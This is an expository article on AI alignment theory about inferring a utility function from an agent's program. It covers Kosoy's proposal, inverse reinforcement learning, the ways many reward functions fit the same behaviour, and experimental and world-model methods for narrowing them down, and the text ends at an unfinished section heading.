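# Inferring a utility function from an agent's program, and choosing among the utility functions that fit

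## What does it mean to infer a utility function from a program?

A utility function assigns a number to each way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes that someone wants more. Economists and decision theorists usually start from such a function and work out what a rational agent would do. Inferring a utility function reverses this, starting from an agent and looking for the function. One version of the problem, which starts from the agent's complete source code, comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that do what people want. The main proposal for solving this version is by Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works mostly in mathematics.

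Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. But Levine adds that a friendly goal is not enough. If the pizza drone's map labels a highway as the delivery address, the drone will set the pizza down in traffic. A bystander who sees only the landing can't tell whether the drone's goal is to leave pizzas on highways or whether its goal is to feed a customer and its map is wrong. Most of the trouble with inferring utility functions comes from cases like this.

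### Agents, programs and utility functions

In the standard framework, set out in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), an *agent* sends signals called actions to an *environment*, which sends back signals called perceptions (or observations). The drone's actions are its motor commands, and its observations are camera images. The wind, the street and the customer are part of the environment. The agent's *history* is the list of everything it has done and observed so far.

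A *policy* is a rule that takes a history and gives the next action. "Descend if the camera shows the right house number, otherwise keep flying" is a crude policy. A policy covers every possible history, including those that never occur, so the drone's policy determines what the drone would do in a hailstorm even if it only ever flies in sunshine.

A *program* is the source code that computes the policy. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Filan that the code takes past observations and actions as input and produces a new action as output. Many programs can compute the same policy. If an engineer rewrites the drone's code in another language, the program changes but the drone flies exactly as before. The difference can still matter to someone who reads the code. Levine describes CliqueBot, a program that plays a game in which it can cooperate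 with its opponent or betray it. CliqueBot cooperates only if the opponent's source code matches its own byte for byte, so it betrays a copy of itself that someone has formatted differently.

A *reward function* gives each step a number, and the agent's total is the sum. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), the environment answers every action with an observation and a reward. If the agent runs forever, the sum may be infinite, so theorists usually discount later rewards. If each step is worth 0.9 of the one before, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. A discounted sum of rewards is one kind of *utility function*. A utility function can also give a number to a whole history or outcome at once, such as 1 if the pizza arrives before noon and 0 if it doesn't. It can even depend on things that the agent never observes, which a reward computed only from the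 agent's own observations and actions cannot do. In the conversation with Filan, Kosoy gives the example that she cares about a person's suffering even if she does not see the person.

Agents rarely know which outcome an action will bring. A *prior* is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to the possibilities before it has seen any evidence. Suppose the drone's prior puts the customer at the front door with probability 0.75 and at the back door with probability 0.25, and its utility is 1 if the pizza lands next to the customer and 0 otherwise. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Landing at the front has an expected utility of 0.75 and landing at the back has 0.25, so a rational drone lands at the front. If its probabilities are right, it will leave the pizza in the wrong place one time in four, even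 though its reasoning is correct.

The last term is *description complexity*, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a million zeros has a tiny K, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Switching programming languages changes K by at most a constant, because a translator from one language to another has a fixed length.

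Theorists use program length to build priors that favour simple hypotheses. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives the example of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which assigns a prior of 2^(−n) to an environment program of n bits. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gets 1/1,048,576. This is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, and it works for candidate utility functions as well as candidate environments.

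### The problem

Kosoy stated the problem in an early online discussion, years before she had the full mathematics for it. Given a program A, the AI looks for the utility function U for which it would be most reasonable to call A an intelligent agent with utility function U.

This reverses the problem in *Universal Intelligence*, which proposes that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and evaluates an agent against given goals. Kosoy's problem is to infer the goal from a given program, using intelligence as the test. A candidate utility function gets credit if the program does well by it. (Her later score for this, g, compares the program with policies drawn at random.) Doing well can't be the only test, because a utility function that assigns 1 to doing exactly what the program does, and 0 to anything else, passes perfectly for any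 program, including one that does nothing.

### Why alignment researchers want an answer

An AI that is supposed to help someone needs a standard for what counts as help, and nobody knows how to write that standard down. In a familiar example from Levine, a company wants its content recommender to benefit users but leaves "benefit" undefined and measures success by time spent on the platform. Content that leaves people angry or addicted can then score well because it holds their attention. A person's full utility function would have to cover far more than online content, so it is tempting to have the AI infer the function from the person instead.

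Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. It requires an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward. Mindermann and Armstrong stress that human planning departs from rationality in systematic ways, so the simplest assumption, that people choose the best action available to them, is false. They also stress that researchers had paid little attention to the general case, in which the agent's degree of rationality is unknown. A method that treats every action as optimal will infer that a person wants the results of their mistakes, and an AI that acts on this inference will help the person make more of them.

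In that early discussion, Kosoy addressed human imperfection by asking whether a utility function is a good standard for judging human decisions, rather than whether it describes human behaviour well. As evidence, she noted that people already call departures from utility maximisation "cognitive biases", which is a criticism. Someone who notices a bias in their own conduct usually concludes that it was stupid to do X and that they should have done Y, not that they have no idea what they want. On her account, the task is therefore to split behaviour into a rational part and an irrational part, and to infer the utility function from the rational part.

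She also argued that the inference is most likely possible, because otherwise values would have to exist on some plane outside the physical universe. This seems right, but it supports only the view that the physical facts about a person determine what they value, if anything does. It doesn't show that their behaviour alone is enough to infer their values, or that anyone could find the right procedure.

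An example from Kosoy shows what the split is meant to achieve. An agent is ill and must choose between a conventional pill and a homeopathic one. It starts out 90% confident that homeopathy works better, then sees the result of a controlled trial. When it has time to think, it works out whether the trial is a guide to which medicine works and chooses accordingly. When it has no time, it relies on its prior and takes the homeopathic pill. If the hurried cases are common enough, the agent takes homeopathic pills most of the time, so counting its choices would suggest that it prefers them. Kosoy's inference is still supposed to return a utility function that favours the pill that works, which in the real world is the conventional one, because a wish to get well and limited time to think together explain both sorts of choice.

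The example depends on attributing the right beliefs to the agent as well as the right utility function. Kosoy granted that searching for both at once might overfit by finding a contrived, meaningless pair that matches the behaviour. She hoped the correct formalism would strike a balance, but said she had no watertight argument that it would.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked Kosoy about a different case, a committee whose members want different things. The right answer to what the committee wants seems to be the result of some bargain among them, and Christiano asked whether looking for the preferences the committee satisfies most effectively would find that bargain. Kosoy replied that if the members cooperate efficiently, so that no change of plan could make one better off without making another worse off, then their joint choices maximise some weighted sum of their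 utility functions, and the inference can find something close to it. Christiano answered that real committees have mostly not reached an efficient compromise, and that assuming they have dodges the difficulty. His complaint is fair, and it applies to more than committees. Kosoy herself saw no difference in principle between an imperfectly rational committee and a single imperfectly rational agent.

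### Twenty rounds with two buttons

People are too complicated to test these ideas on, so this example uses an agent small enough to check by hand. The agent is a program that presses either a green button or a blue button in each of 20 rounds. Its input each round is the round number and the list of its earlier presses. It presses blue in rounds 7 and 13 and green in all the others.

Two utility functions are plausible candidates. The first assigns 1 to each green press and 0 to each blue press, so the program scores 18 out of a possible 20. The second is the same except that it assigns 1 to blue and 0 to green in rounds 7 and 13, so the program scores all 20. The second takes longer to describe because it has to specify those two rounds. There are 190 ways to pick two rounds out of 20, so specifying one pair takes about 8 bits.

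How much an observer has to go on depends on what they start from.

With a finite *record of behaviour*, the observer has only the 20 presses. This is the usual position of someone studying a person or an animal. Many policies would leave the same record. For example, one policy presses blue in round 7 whatever has happened before, while another does so only if the first six presses were all green. In the actual run the first six presses were all green, so both policies fit the record.

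The *whole policy* closes that gap. The number of possible histories the program could face doubles each round, from one in round 1 to 524,288 in round 20, for a total of 1,048,575. The policy covers all of them, including the 20 in the record. The observer can now look up what the program would do in round 8 after seven blue presses, even though no run will ever reach that history. Suppose the earlier presses turn out to make no difference, and the program presses blue in rounds 7 and 13 in every possible history.

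With the *source code*, the observer can recover the policy by running the program on each history, given enough computing time, and can also see how the program chooses which colour to press. One program might check a list of rounds in which to press blue. Another might select green in every round and pass the selection to a second routine, which swaps the colours in rounds 7 and 13. Both programs have the same policy, but the second looks more like an agent that wants green and sometimes presses the wrong colour. That difference seems useful for separating wishes from errors, but a programmer could have written either program for either purpose. Nobody has anything like source code for a human being, and Kosoy's early suggestion was to give the AI either an emulation of the person's brain or enough observations to build its own model.

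The two utility functions imply different actions for an AI that has to help the program through another run and can cover one of the buttons before each press. Under the first, green is better and the program slipped in rounds 7 and 13, so the AI should cover the blue button in round 7. Under the second, blue is better in those two rounds, so the AI should cover the green button in round 7 instead.

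## Why do many utility functions fit the same agent?

An observer couldn't tell from the button program whether its blue presses in rounds 7 and 13 were slips. Now suppose the agent never slips, so it always takes an action with the highest expected utility by its own beliefs, and the observer knows this and has the agent's full program. The observer still can't narrow the candidates down to one utility function. Some of the candidates express the same preferences in different units, but others would lead an AI that acted on them to do opposite things.

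### Ways to change the function and keep the behaviour

The simplest utility function that fits any agent is a constant, U(h) = k for every history h. Every policy then has expected utility k, so the agent's policy is optimal. A reward of zero at every step has the same effect. An observer can rule out constants by assuming that the agent spreads its choices over all the actions it rates as equally good, since an indifferent agent would then take every available action at least sometimes. But many programs break ties by taking the first option on a list, so the assumption is false for them.

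*Rescaling and shifting* replaces U with aU + b, where a is positive. A policy with expected utility E[U] now has expected utility aE[U] + b, so the ranking of policies stays the same. For example, an agent that wants the warmest room picks the same room whether temperature is measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Adding a constant to a reward function can change which policy is best if the agent's actions affect when the run ends. If the run never ends, adding b to the reward at every step adds b/(1 − γ) to every policy's total, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, every policy gains 10b, so their ranking stays the same. But if a drone loses 1 point for each step it spends in the air and the run stops when it lands, it will land as soon as it can. If 2 is added to the reward for every step in the air, the drone gains 1 point a step by flying, so it never lands.

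*Potential shaping* attaches a number Φ(s) to each state s and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the discounted extra terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …, and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), so every policy's total from a given start shifts by the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the converse, which is that no change depending only on the transition, other than shaping, rescaling and shifting, preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

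Shaping can make a reward function look strange. Suppose a drone can be at the depot, in the street or at the customer's door, where the run ends. It gets 1 for reaching the door from the street and 0 for any other move, and γ is 0.9. If Φ is 5 in the street and 0 elsewhere, the shaped reward is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for flying from the depot to the street, 1 − 5 = −4 for delivering from the street, and 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 for each step spent hovering in the street. Someone who saw only these rewards would guess that the drone likes being in the street and dislikes delivering. But the total discounted reward from the depot is still 0.9 for making a delivery (4.5 − 0.9 × 4) and still 0 for flying to the street and hovering there forever (4.5 − 4.5).

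If an action has several possible results, the observer can also move reward between them without changing the average. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call this S′-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Suppose a parcel that the drone drops over a balcony in gusty wind lands on the balcony half the time and in the street the other half. One reward function gives 1 for the balcony and 0 for the street. Another gives −9 for the balcony and 10 for the street. Both average 0.5, and since the drone compares averages, it behaves the same way under either.

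The *behaviour-matching utility function* fits any deterministic program. For a policy π, it is

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π would take at that point, and 0 otherwise.

Following π earns 1 whatever the environment does, and no policy can earn more. Unlike a constant utility function, this one makes every real departure from π strictly worse, so requiring a utility function to clearly favour the agent's own policy doesn't rule it out.

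An agent that randomises needs a slightly different construction. Suppose an agent gets a bonus for being unpredictable, so randomising isn't a mistake. In the standard model, it chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of that action's value. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that the logarithm of the agent's own policy is then a reward function that reproduces the policy. If the agent presses green with probability 0.9 and blue with probability 0.1, the rewards are ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105 and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.303, and their exponentials are 0.9 and 0.1 again. Because the exponentials add up to 1, every later state has a value of ln 1 = 0, so each action's value is just its immediate reward.

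The last change alters the agent's probabilities and utilities together. The expected utility of an action a is the sum over states s of p(s)u(a, s), where p is probability and u is utility. If we multiply a state's probability by a positive number c and divide every action's utility in that state by c, each product stays the same. If the new probabilities no longer add up to 1, we can divide them all by their total. This divides every action's expected utility by the same positive number, so the ranking of actions doesn't change.

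The pizza drone gave the front door a probability of 0.75 and the back door 0.25, with a utility of 1 for reaching the customer at either. A drone that gives each door a probability of 0.5, but assigns a utility of 1.5 to a front-door delivery and 0.5 to a back-door delivery, has the same expected utilities, 0.75 and 0.25. The first drone prefers the front door because it assigns that door a higher probability, while the second prefers it because it assigns a front-door delivery three times the utility.

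Watching the drones learn doesn't distinguish them either. Suppose both see a light at the back that is six times as likely if the customer is there. The first drone now values the front door at 0.75 and the back door at 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. The second values the front at 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and the back at 0.5 × 6 × 0.5 = 1.5. Both switch to the back door, by the same two-to-one ratio. Decision theorists often rule out this trade between probability and utility by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. That assumption is reasonable for pizza, but the drone's behaviour can't confirm it.

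Beliefs alone can even explain an agent's behavior. An agent that never presses blue may be convinced that blue destroys the world, and then almost any utility function that ranks destruction last will fit.

### Which rewards make a policy optimal?

With beliefs held fixed, it is possible to describe every reward function that fits an optimal agent. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this for environments with finitely many states. They assume that the observer knows how likely each action is to lead from any state to any other, and that reward depends only on the state. R is then a list with one number per state. For convenience, rename the actions so that the agent's choice in every state is a₁, and write P with an action's name for the table of that action's transition probabilities. The condition, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018)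 sets it out, is that for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state.

The formula is easier to read from right to left. Let V be the list of state values, where a state's value is the total discounted reward the agent expects from there on. This equals the state's own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so V = R + γP_a₁V, and solving for V gives (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R. The condition then reduces to P_a₁V ≥ P_aV, which means that the agent's action has to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition this way from Bellman's optimality condition, which states that an optimal action maximises immediate reward plus the value of what follows.

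Suppose a robot can be in the kitchen or the hall. At each step it can go to either room or stay where it is, and it always chooses the kitchen. With γ = 0.9, the kitchen is worth 10R(kitchen), because the robot stays there forever, and the hall is worth R(hall) + 9R(kitchen). The robot's policy is optimal if the kitchen is worth at least as much as the hall, which simplifies to R(kitchen) ≥ R(hall). So rewards of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall fit, and so do −4 and −5, or 1,000 and 3, or 0 and 0. Even knowing the robot's whole policy rules out only half the possible pairs of rewards.

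Ng and Russell call this degeneracy, and they suggest two rules of thumb for choosing among the reward functions that fit. One is to choose the function that puts the agent's action furthest ahead of the next best action, with a cap on the size of any reward so that the gap can't grow without limit. The other is to keep rewards small by penalising the sum of their absolute values, so that most states get zero reward. Both can go into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Ng and Russell also give a version for large state spaces, where reward is a weighted sum of chosen features, and another for an observer who has only sample runs.

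In the robot's case, with rewards capped at 1 in either direction, the preference for a wide gap gives the kitchen 1 and the hall −1. That might be badly wrong about a robot whose actual rewards are 1 and 0.9. Raising the penalty on size doesn't recover those rewards. The answer stays at 1 and −1 until the penalty is large enough, then drops to zero for both rooms, which is the useless constant again. These rules are sensible defaults for an engineer who needs some reward function to train a machine. But they are weak evidence about what the robot wants, because changing the penalty can change the answer even when the robot stays the same.

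### What other data would leave open

An observer might have better data than the agent's choices. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity each common kind of data leaves, assuming the observer has an unlimited amount of it and knows how it arises from the reward. They treat a data source as a function from reward functions to data. An observer who has only that source cannot distinguish two reward functions that produce the same data. In the table, a step is *impossible* if the environment never allows it, and *unreachable* if no run from a permitted starting state can get to it.

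| What the observer has | What stays open |
|---|---|
| The expected total reward of each action in each state | Redistribution |
| The policy of an agent that chooses better actions more often, in the standard exponential form | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Runs of an optimal agent in one environment | The same, plus nearly any reward in states the agent never visits |
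| The exact total reward of every complete run | Shaping with Φ = 0 at the start, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons between complete runs | Shaping with equal Φ at every starting state, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons between fragments of runs | Rewards for impossible steps only |
| Preferences between lotteries over complete runs | Shaping with equal Φ at every starting state, positive rescaling, and rewards for unreachable steps |

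From a perfect agent's program, we can learn at most which actions are optimal in each state, and many reward functions fit that information. We can build one by choosing any value Ψ(s) for each state, then setting the rewards so that an action's reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state equals Ψ(s) for every optimal action and is lower, by any amount, for every other action. For example, with γ = 0.9, we can set Ψ to 10 everywhere and give a reward of 1 for the agent's action and 0 for any other. The agent's action is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and any other action is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. This is the behaviour-matching function again, with the reward given at each step.

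A noisy agent can reveal more than a perfect one. If an agent always picks green over blue, we learn only that it values green more. When it sometimes picks blue, we can use the frequency of that choice to estimate how much more it values green. In the exponential model, with the noise setting at 1, an agent that picks green 73% of the time values it about 1 unit above blue, and one that picks green 88% of the time values it about 2 units above. This works only if the noise has the form the model assumes, and Skalse and colleagues accept that the noise in human demonstrations rarely does.

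Even when the noise has exactly the right form, more observations in the same environment don't remove the ambiguity from potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes that this limit holds no matter how rich the data is. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from finite sets of states and actions to much more general sets, including continuous ones.

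### When the difference matters

Whether this ambiguity is a problem depends on how the inferred utility function will be used. Skalse and colleagues consider ambiguity harmless for a purpose if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result for that purpose. By this test, most of the data sources in the table are good enough to compute an optimal policy for the same environment.

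This is less reassuring than it sounds, because if the agent is already perfect and the AI faces exactly the same choices, the AI can copy the agent without using a utility function. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient, wanted a reward function because it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The reward function is useful when someone transfers it to an AI with different options or better information, which is also when most of the ambiguities start to matter.

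Rescaling a utility function over outcomes by a positive constant, or shifting it by any constant, doesn't change which acts maximize expected utility, whatever the agent's options and beliefs.

Potential shaping is nearly as safe, since it works for any transition probabilities, but the AI must discount the future at the same rate as the original agent. For example, an AI might use the shaped drone rewards from earlier with a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9. Delivering from the depot is then worth 4.5 − 0.5 × 4 = 2.5, and hovering in the street forever is worth 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, so the AI hovers. With the unshaped rewards, the same AI would deliver, because delivering is worth 0.5 and hovering is worth 0.

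Changes that preserve only the *best* action are much more dangerous. Suppose a man always orders coffee at a café that also serves tea and water. Utilities of 3 for coffee, 2 for tea and 1 for water fit his behaviour, and so do 3 for coffee, 1 for tea and 2 for water. If he sends an assistant to a shop that has run out of coffee, it will bring back tea if it inferred the first set of utilities and water if it inferred the second.

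Better information has the same effect on the trade between beliefs and utilities. Suppose an AI takes over from the pizza drone and has good evidence that the customer is at the back door with probability 0.6. It keeps the inferred utility function and uses its own probabilities:

| Reading of the drone | Value of landing at the front | Value of landing at the back | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
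| Thought the front more likely, values both deliveries at 1 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | Lands at the back |
| Thought the doors equally likely, values them at 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | Lands at the front |

This case seems the most worrying for alignment, because the hope is that an AI will know more than the people it helps. If it mistakes their false beliefs for odd tastes, it will keep serving those supposed tastes even after it learns the truth.

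Redistributing the parcel rewards makes a difference when the weather changes. Suppose that in calm air the parcel lands on the balcony 90% of the time. If the reward is 1 for the balcony and 0 for the street, dropping the parcel has an expected reward of 0.9. If the reward is −9 for the balcony and 10 for the street, the expected reward is −8.1 + 1 = −7.1. An AI that can fly home for a reward of 0 should drop the parcel in the first case and go home in the second, although the two reward functions were indistinguishable in the wind.

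Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. For any reward function and any two environments, there is another reward function that differs from it only by redistribution in the first environment, so each action has the same average reward there. In the second environment, the new function gives any chosen average reward to each action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two environments. The proof needs rewards that depend on what happens after an action. An observer can avoid this result by assuming that reward depends only on the state and the action, but that would mean assuming that the drone cares about dropping parcels and not about where they land.

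The behaviour-matching function is a terrible guide for an AI. Suppose the AI can add a third button to the agent's panel that does everything the green button does and also pays the agent's rent. The agent's old program never presses this button, so the function assigns 0 to any history in which someone presses it. An AI that maximised the function would therefore leave the panel unchanged. The constant function is also useless as a guide, because every action maximises it.

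### Does every program maximise some utility function?

People sometimes say that every program maximises some utility function, and this is true in the sense they usually mean. Any deterministic program, whether a chess engine or a thermostat, maximises its behaviour-matching function, which assigns the highest utility to whatever the program does.

Every possible program maximises some utility function, so learning that a particular program does so rules out nothing it might do next. Writing down the behaviour-matching function doesn't help either, because finding the utility it assigns to a new history requires running the program to see what it would have done. The function only restates the policy in a different format. A short routine turns either into the other, so their shortest descriptions are about the same length.

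The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is different from this claim and more substantive. Under this theorem, if preferences between lotteries meet certain consistency conditions, then some utility function represents them, and it is unique up to rescaling and shifting. Preferences can fail those conditions. For example, no utility function can represent the preferences of someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea.

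The claim about programs likewise gains content once we limit what the utility function can depend on. Consider a robot that walks back and forth between the kitchen and the hall forever. If reward depends only on which room the robot is in, leaving the kitchen is optimal only if the hall is worth at least as much, and leaving the hall is optimal only if the kitchen is worth at least as much. The rooms must therefore have equal value, and so equal rewards. Only constant reward functions fit, so the robot isn't maximising a reward for being in a room in any interesting sense. But that conclusion depends on the limit the observer chose. If reward can also depend on actions, the robot might be maximising a reward for walking.

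## Does seeing the agent in every situation remove the ambiguity?

Someone who has an agent's program can run it on any input, including inputs the agent would never meet in practice. This removes the ambiguities that come from watching the agent in a single environment. An observer with the program of the man who always orders coffee could simulate a café with no coffee and see whether he orders tea or water. Running the drone's program in calm air would distinguish the two sets of parcel rewards that looked the same in gusty wind.

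No number of runs can rule out the behaviour-matching utility function, because it fits every run. An observer can exclude it only by assuming something about what the agent might care about, for example that the agent values states of the world in the same way in every environment.

### Choosing the agent's environment

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much an experimenter can learn under that assumption. Their experimenter decides where each action leads, watches the agent's optimal policy, then changes the environment and watches again. The states and the agent's reward for each state stay the same throughout.

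In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It might care only about x, or it might also get a smaller reward from square y, which lies on the way. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent prefers y if y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. That rules out the first explanation and gives some idea of how the two rewards compare.

An experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere can measure the rewards as precisely as they like. Suppose a robot's rewards are 1 in the kitchen, 0.6 in the hall and 0 in the cellar. The experimenter first finds the best room with a knockout tournament, in which the robot chooses between two rooms and its choice goes through to the next round. A similar tournament finds the worst. The experimenter then puts the robot in the hall with a lever. If the robot pulls the lever, it goes to the kitchen with some probability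 and otherwise to the cellar, and stays there. If it doesn't pull, it stays in the hall.

When the chance of the kitchen is 50%, the robot stays put, because the hall's utility of 0.6 is more than 0.5. It pulls the lever at 75% and at 62.5%, but stays at 56.25%. From these choices, the experimenter can infer that the hall is worth between 0.5625 and 0.625, on a scale where the cellar is 0 and the kitchen is 1. Each further test halves the range. The method is fast because the experimenter can test every room in the same environment. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of about 0.001, it needs about 30 environments, with ten for each of the two tournaments and ten for the levers.

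Amin and Singh argue that no experiment could remove the two ambiguities that remain. One is the choice of units and zero point for the rewards. The other is that the robot might be indifferent to everything and just happen to choose as if it weren't. Neither seems worth worrying about. Potential shaping doesn't add a third ambiguity, but only because Amin and Singh assume that reward depends only on the state. If reward could also depend on moves between states, none of these experiments could remove the ambiguity from shaping.

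Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who can only put up walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth 0. Their best estimate from a single maze was still off by more than 5 on at least one square. They then used a series of mazes, each chosen to rule out as many reward functions as possible. After 25 mazes the largest error averaged about 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. Someone who has the agent's program has more freedom, because they can simulate any environment the program can take as input.

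### Comparing patient and impatient agents

Sometimes two environments are enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study the noisy agent from the exponential model. They let reward depend on the action as well as the state. For a single environment, they prove that the reward functions that fit a policy π are exactly those of the form

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

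where λ is the noise level, the sum runs over possible next states s′, and v is any list of one number per state. So the observer knows the reward function except for v, which is the agent's own valuation of each state, and the policy gives no information about v at all. With two rooms and two actions, there are four rewards to find. The policy supplies two independent probabilities, so two numbers stay free.

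Consider a robot that can go to the kitchen or the hall at each step. It has a discount factor of 0.9 and a noise level of 1, and it chooses the kitchen 73% of the time from either room, so it values going to the kitchen 1 unit more than going to the hall. There are at least two ways to explain that:

- The robot gets a reward of 1 whenever it moves into the kitchen or chooses to stay there.
- The robot gets a reward of 1.11 for each step that it begins in the kitchen, whatever it does next. It has to wait one step for this reward, so when it chooses, the reward is worth 0.9 × 1.11 = 1.

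Suppose the observer can also watch a less patient robot, with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5. Under the first explanation, this robot also chooses the kitchen 73% of the time. Under the second, the delayed reward is worth only 0.5 × 1.11 ≈ 0.56, so the robot chooses the kitchen about 64% of the time. If the reward is a mixture, with p for choosing the kitchen and q for beginning there, the observer can work out p + 0.9q from the first robot's choices and p + 0.5q from the second's, then solve for p and q.

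Cao and colleagues prove that, in general, if two agents share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or in what their actions do, their policies determine the reward function up to an added constant, as long as the two settings differ enough. The exact condition is that no change in state values, other than adding a constant, could leave the policies in both settings unchanged. The kitchen and hall example meets this condition for any two different discount factors. A known deadline can also determine the reward function up to a constant, with only one agent. On its last step, a robot that gets its reward for choosing the kitchen still chooses it 73% of the time, while one that gets its reward a step later chooses at random because that reward would come after the deadline.

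This method recovers the scale of the rewards, which Amin and Singh's method can't do, but only because the observer knows the noise level. If λ were 2, the same 73% would mean a gap of 2 units. The method is also sensitive to measurement error when the settings are too similar. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, an error of 0.01 in one of the measured gaps becomes an error of 1 in q. This sensitivity matters less if the program outputs exact probabilities than if the observer has to estimate them by sampling. A bigger practical problem is that few programs have an explicit discount factor to change, so an observer would usually have to change the dynamics instead.

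### What if the program has to learn where it is?

Both methods assume that the agent chooses optimally, or with noise of a known form, in every environment. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, think this assumption is unlikely to hold for language model agents. In one of their tests, a language model had to walk to a goal square in a grid that also contained a useless key, and it picked up the key in 17% of runs. An observer who assumed the model was optimal would have to conclude that it values keys.

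Both methods also assume that the agent knows how its actions work in each environment, which can be false even for a perfectly rational program if it has to learn. Suppose nobody tells the robot in the hall the odds, and it starts by giving the kitchen a probability of 0.5. The hall is worth 0.6, so the robot stays, and since pulling the lever is irreversible, it has no reason to experiment. It still stays when the experimenter raises the chance of the kitchen to 75%, then 87.5%, then 99%, so the experimenter wrongly concludes that the robot values the hall as much as the kitchen.

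If the hall were worth 0.4, the same robot would pull the lever every time, even with a 1% chance of the kitchen, and the experimenter would conclude that the hall is as bad as the cellar. The experimenter can then learn only whether the hall is worth more than the robot's first guess about the lever. A sign with the true odds would help if the robot believed it, and practice on a reversible lever would help if the robot learned frequencies correctly. But these are assumptions about the robot's beliefs, and its behaviour can't confirm them, because skewed predictions can produce the same behaviour as skewed utilities.

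Running the agent in more environments doesn't remove the ambiguity. A program that learns has no input except its history, so it can't distinguish two environments that have produced the same history so far. Running it in every possible environment shows the observer only its whole policy, which depends on its beliefs and utilities together.

### Recovering beliefs when the goal is known

An observer who already knows what the agent wants can use the experiment to measure what it believes instead. Levine illustrates a theorem of this kind, by Richens and Everitt, with an agent that chooses between two treatments. A hidden variable affects which treatment works better. The observer changes how common each value of the variable is, tells the agent, and notes when it switches treatment. Suppose the observer knows that treatment B cures 30% of patients whatever the variable's value, while treatment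 A can work only on patients with one particular value. If the agent switches to A once half the patients have that value, it must be acting as if A cures 60% of them, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. By repeating this with other changes, the observer can recover a whole causal model.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that take their goal as an input. The observer gives the agent either-or goals and sees which option it pursues. For example, the observer might tell a drone to make 100 balcony drops and to bet beforehand on whether at most k parcels will land on the balcony or more than k. As the observer varies k, a competent drone changes its bet near 100 times the probability of a successful drop, so the observer can estimate that probability from where the bet changes.

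The agent doesn't have to be very good. Let δ be its failure rate, so that it achieves every goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would, and let n be the number of steps that the goals chain together. The error in a recovered probability P is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an agent that does half as well as the best possible one, and an event with probability 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 101 and at most 0.01 when n is 10,001. But if an agent is optimal only for goals that it must achieve with its next action, its policy may reveal nothing about the probabilities. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank at about the predicted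 rate. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment. The extended theorem needs only goals that combine two alternatives.

The theorem's method recovers the real environment's probabilities because it assumes that the agent does well in the real environment. That assumption fails for a drone whose map marks a highway as the delivery address, so an observer who wants to recover the map needs a different assumption. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent instead does well according to its own model, the same method returns that model, including its mistakes.

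For inferring a utility function, though, the main limitation is that the observer has to supply the goal. The observer can do this with a program that accepts instructions and pursues whatever goal it receives, but a person or a program with a fixed aim has no such input.

### Predicting what the agent would do next

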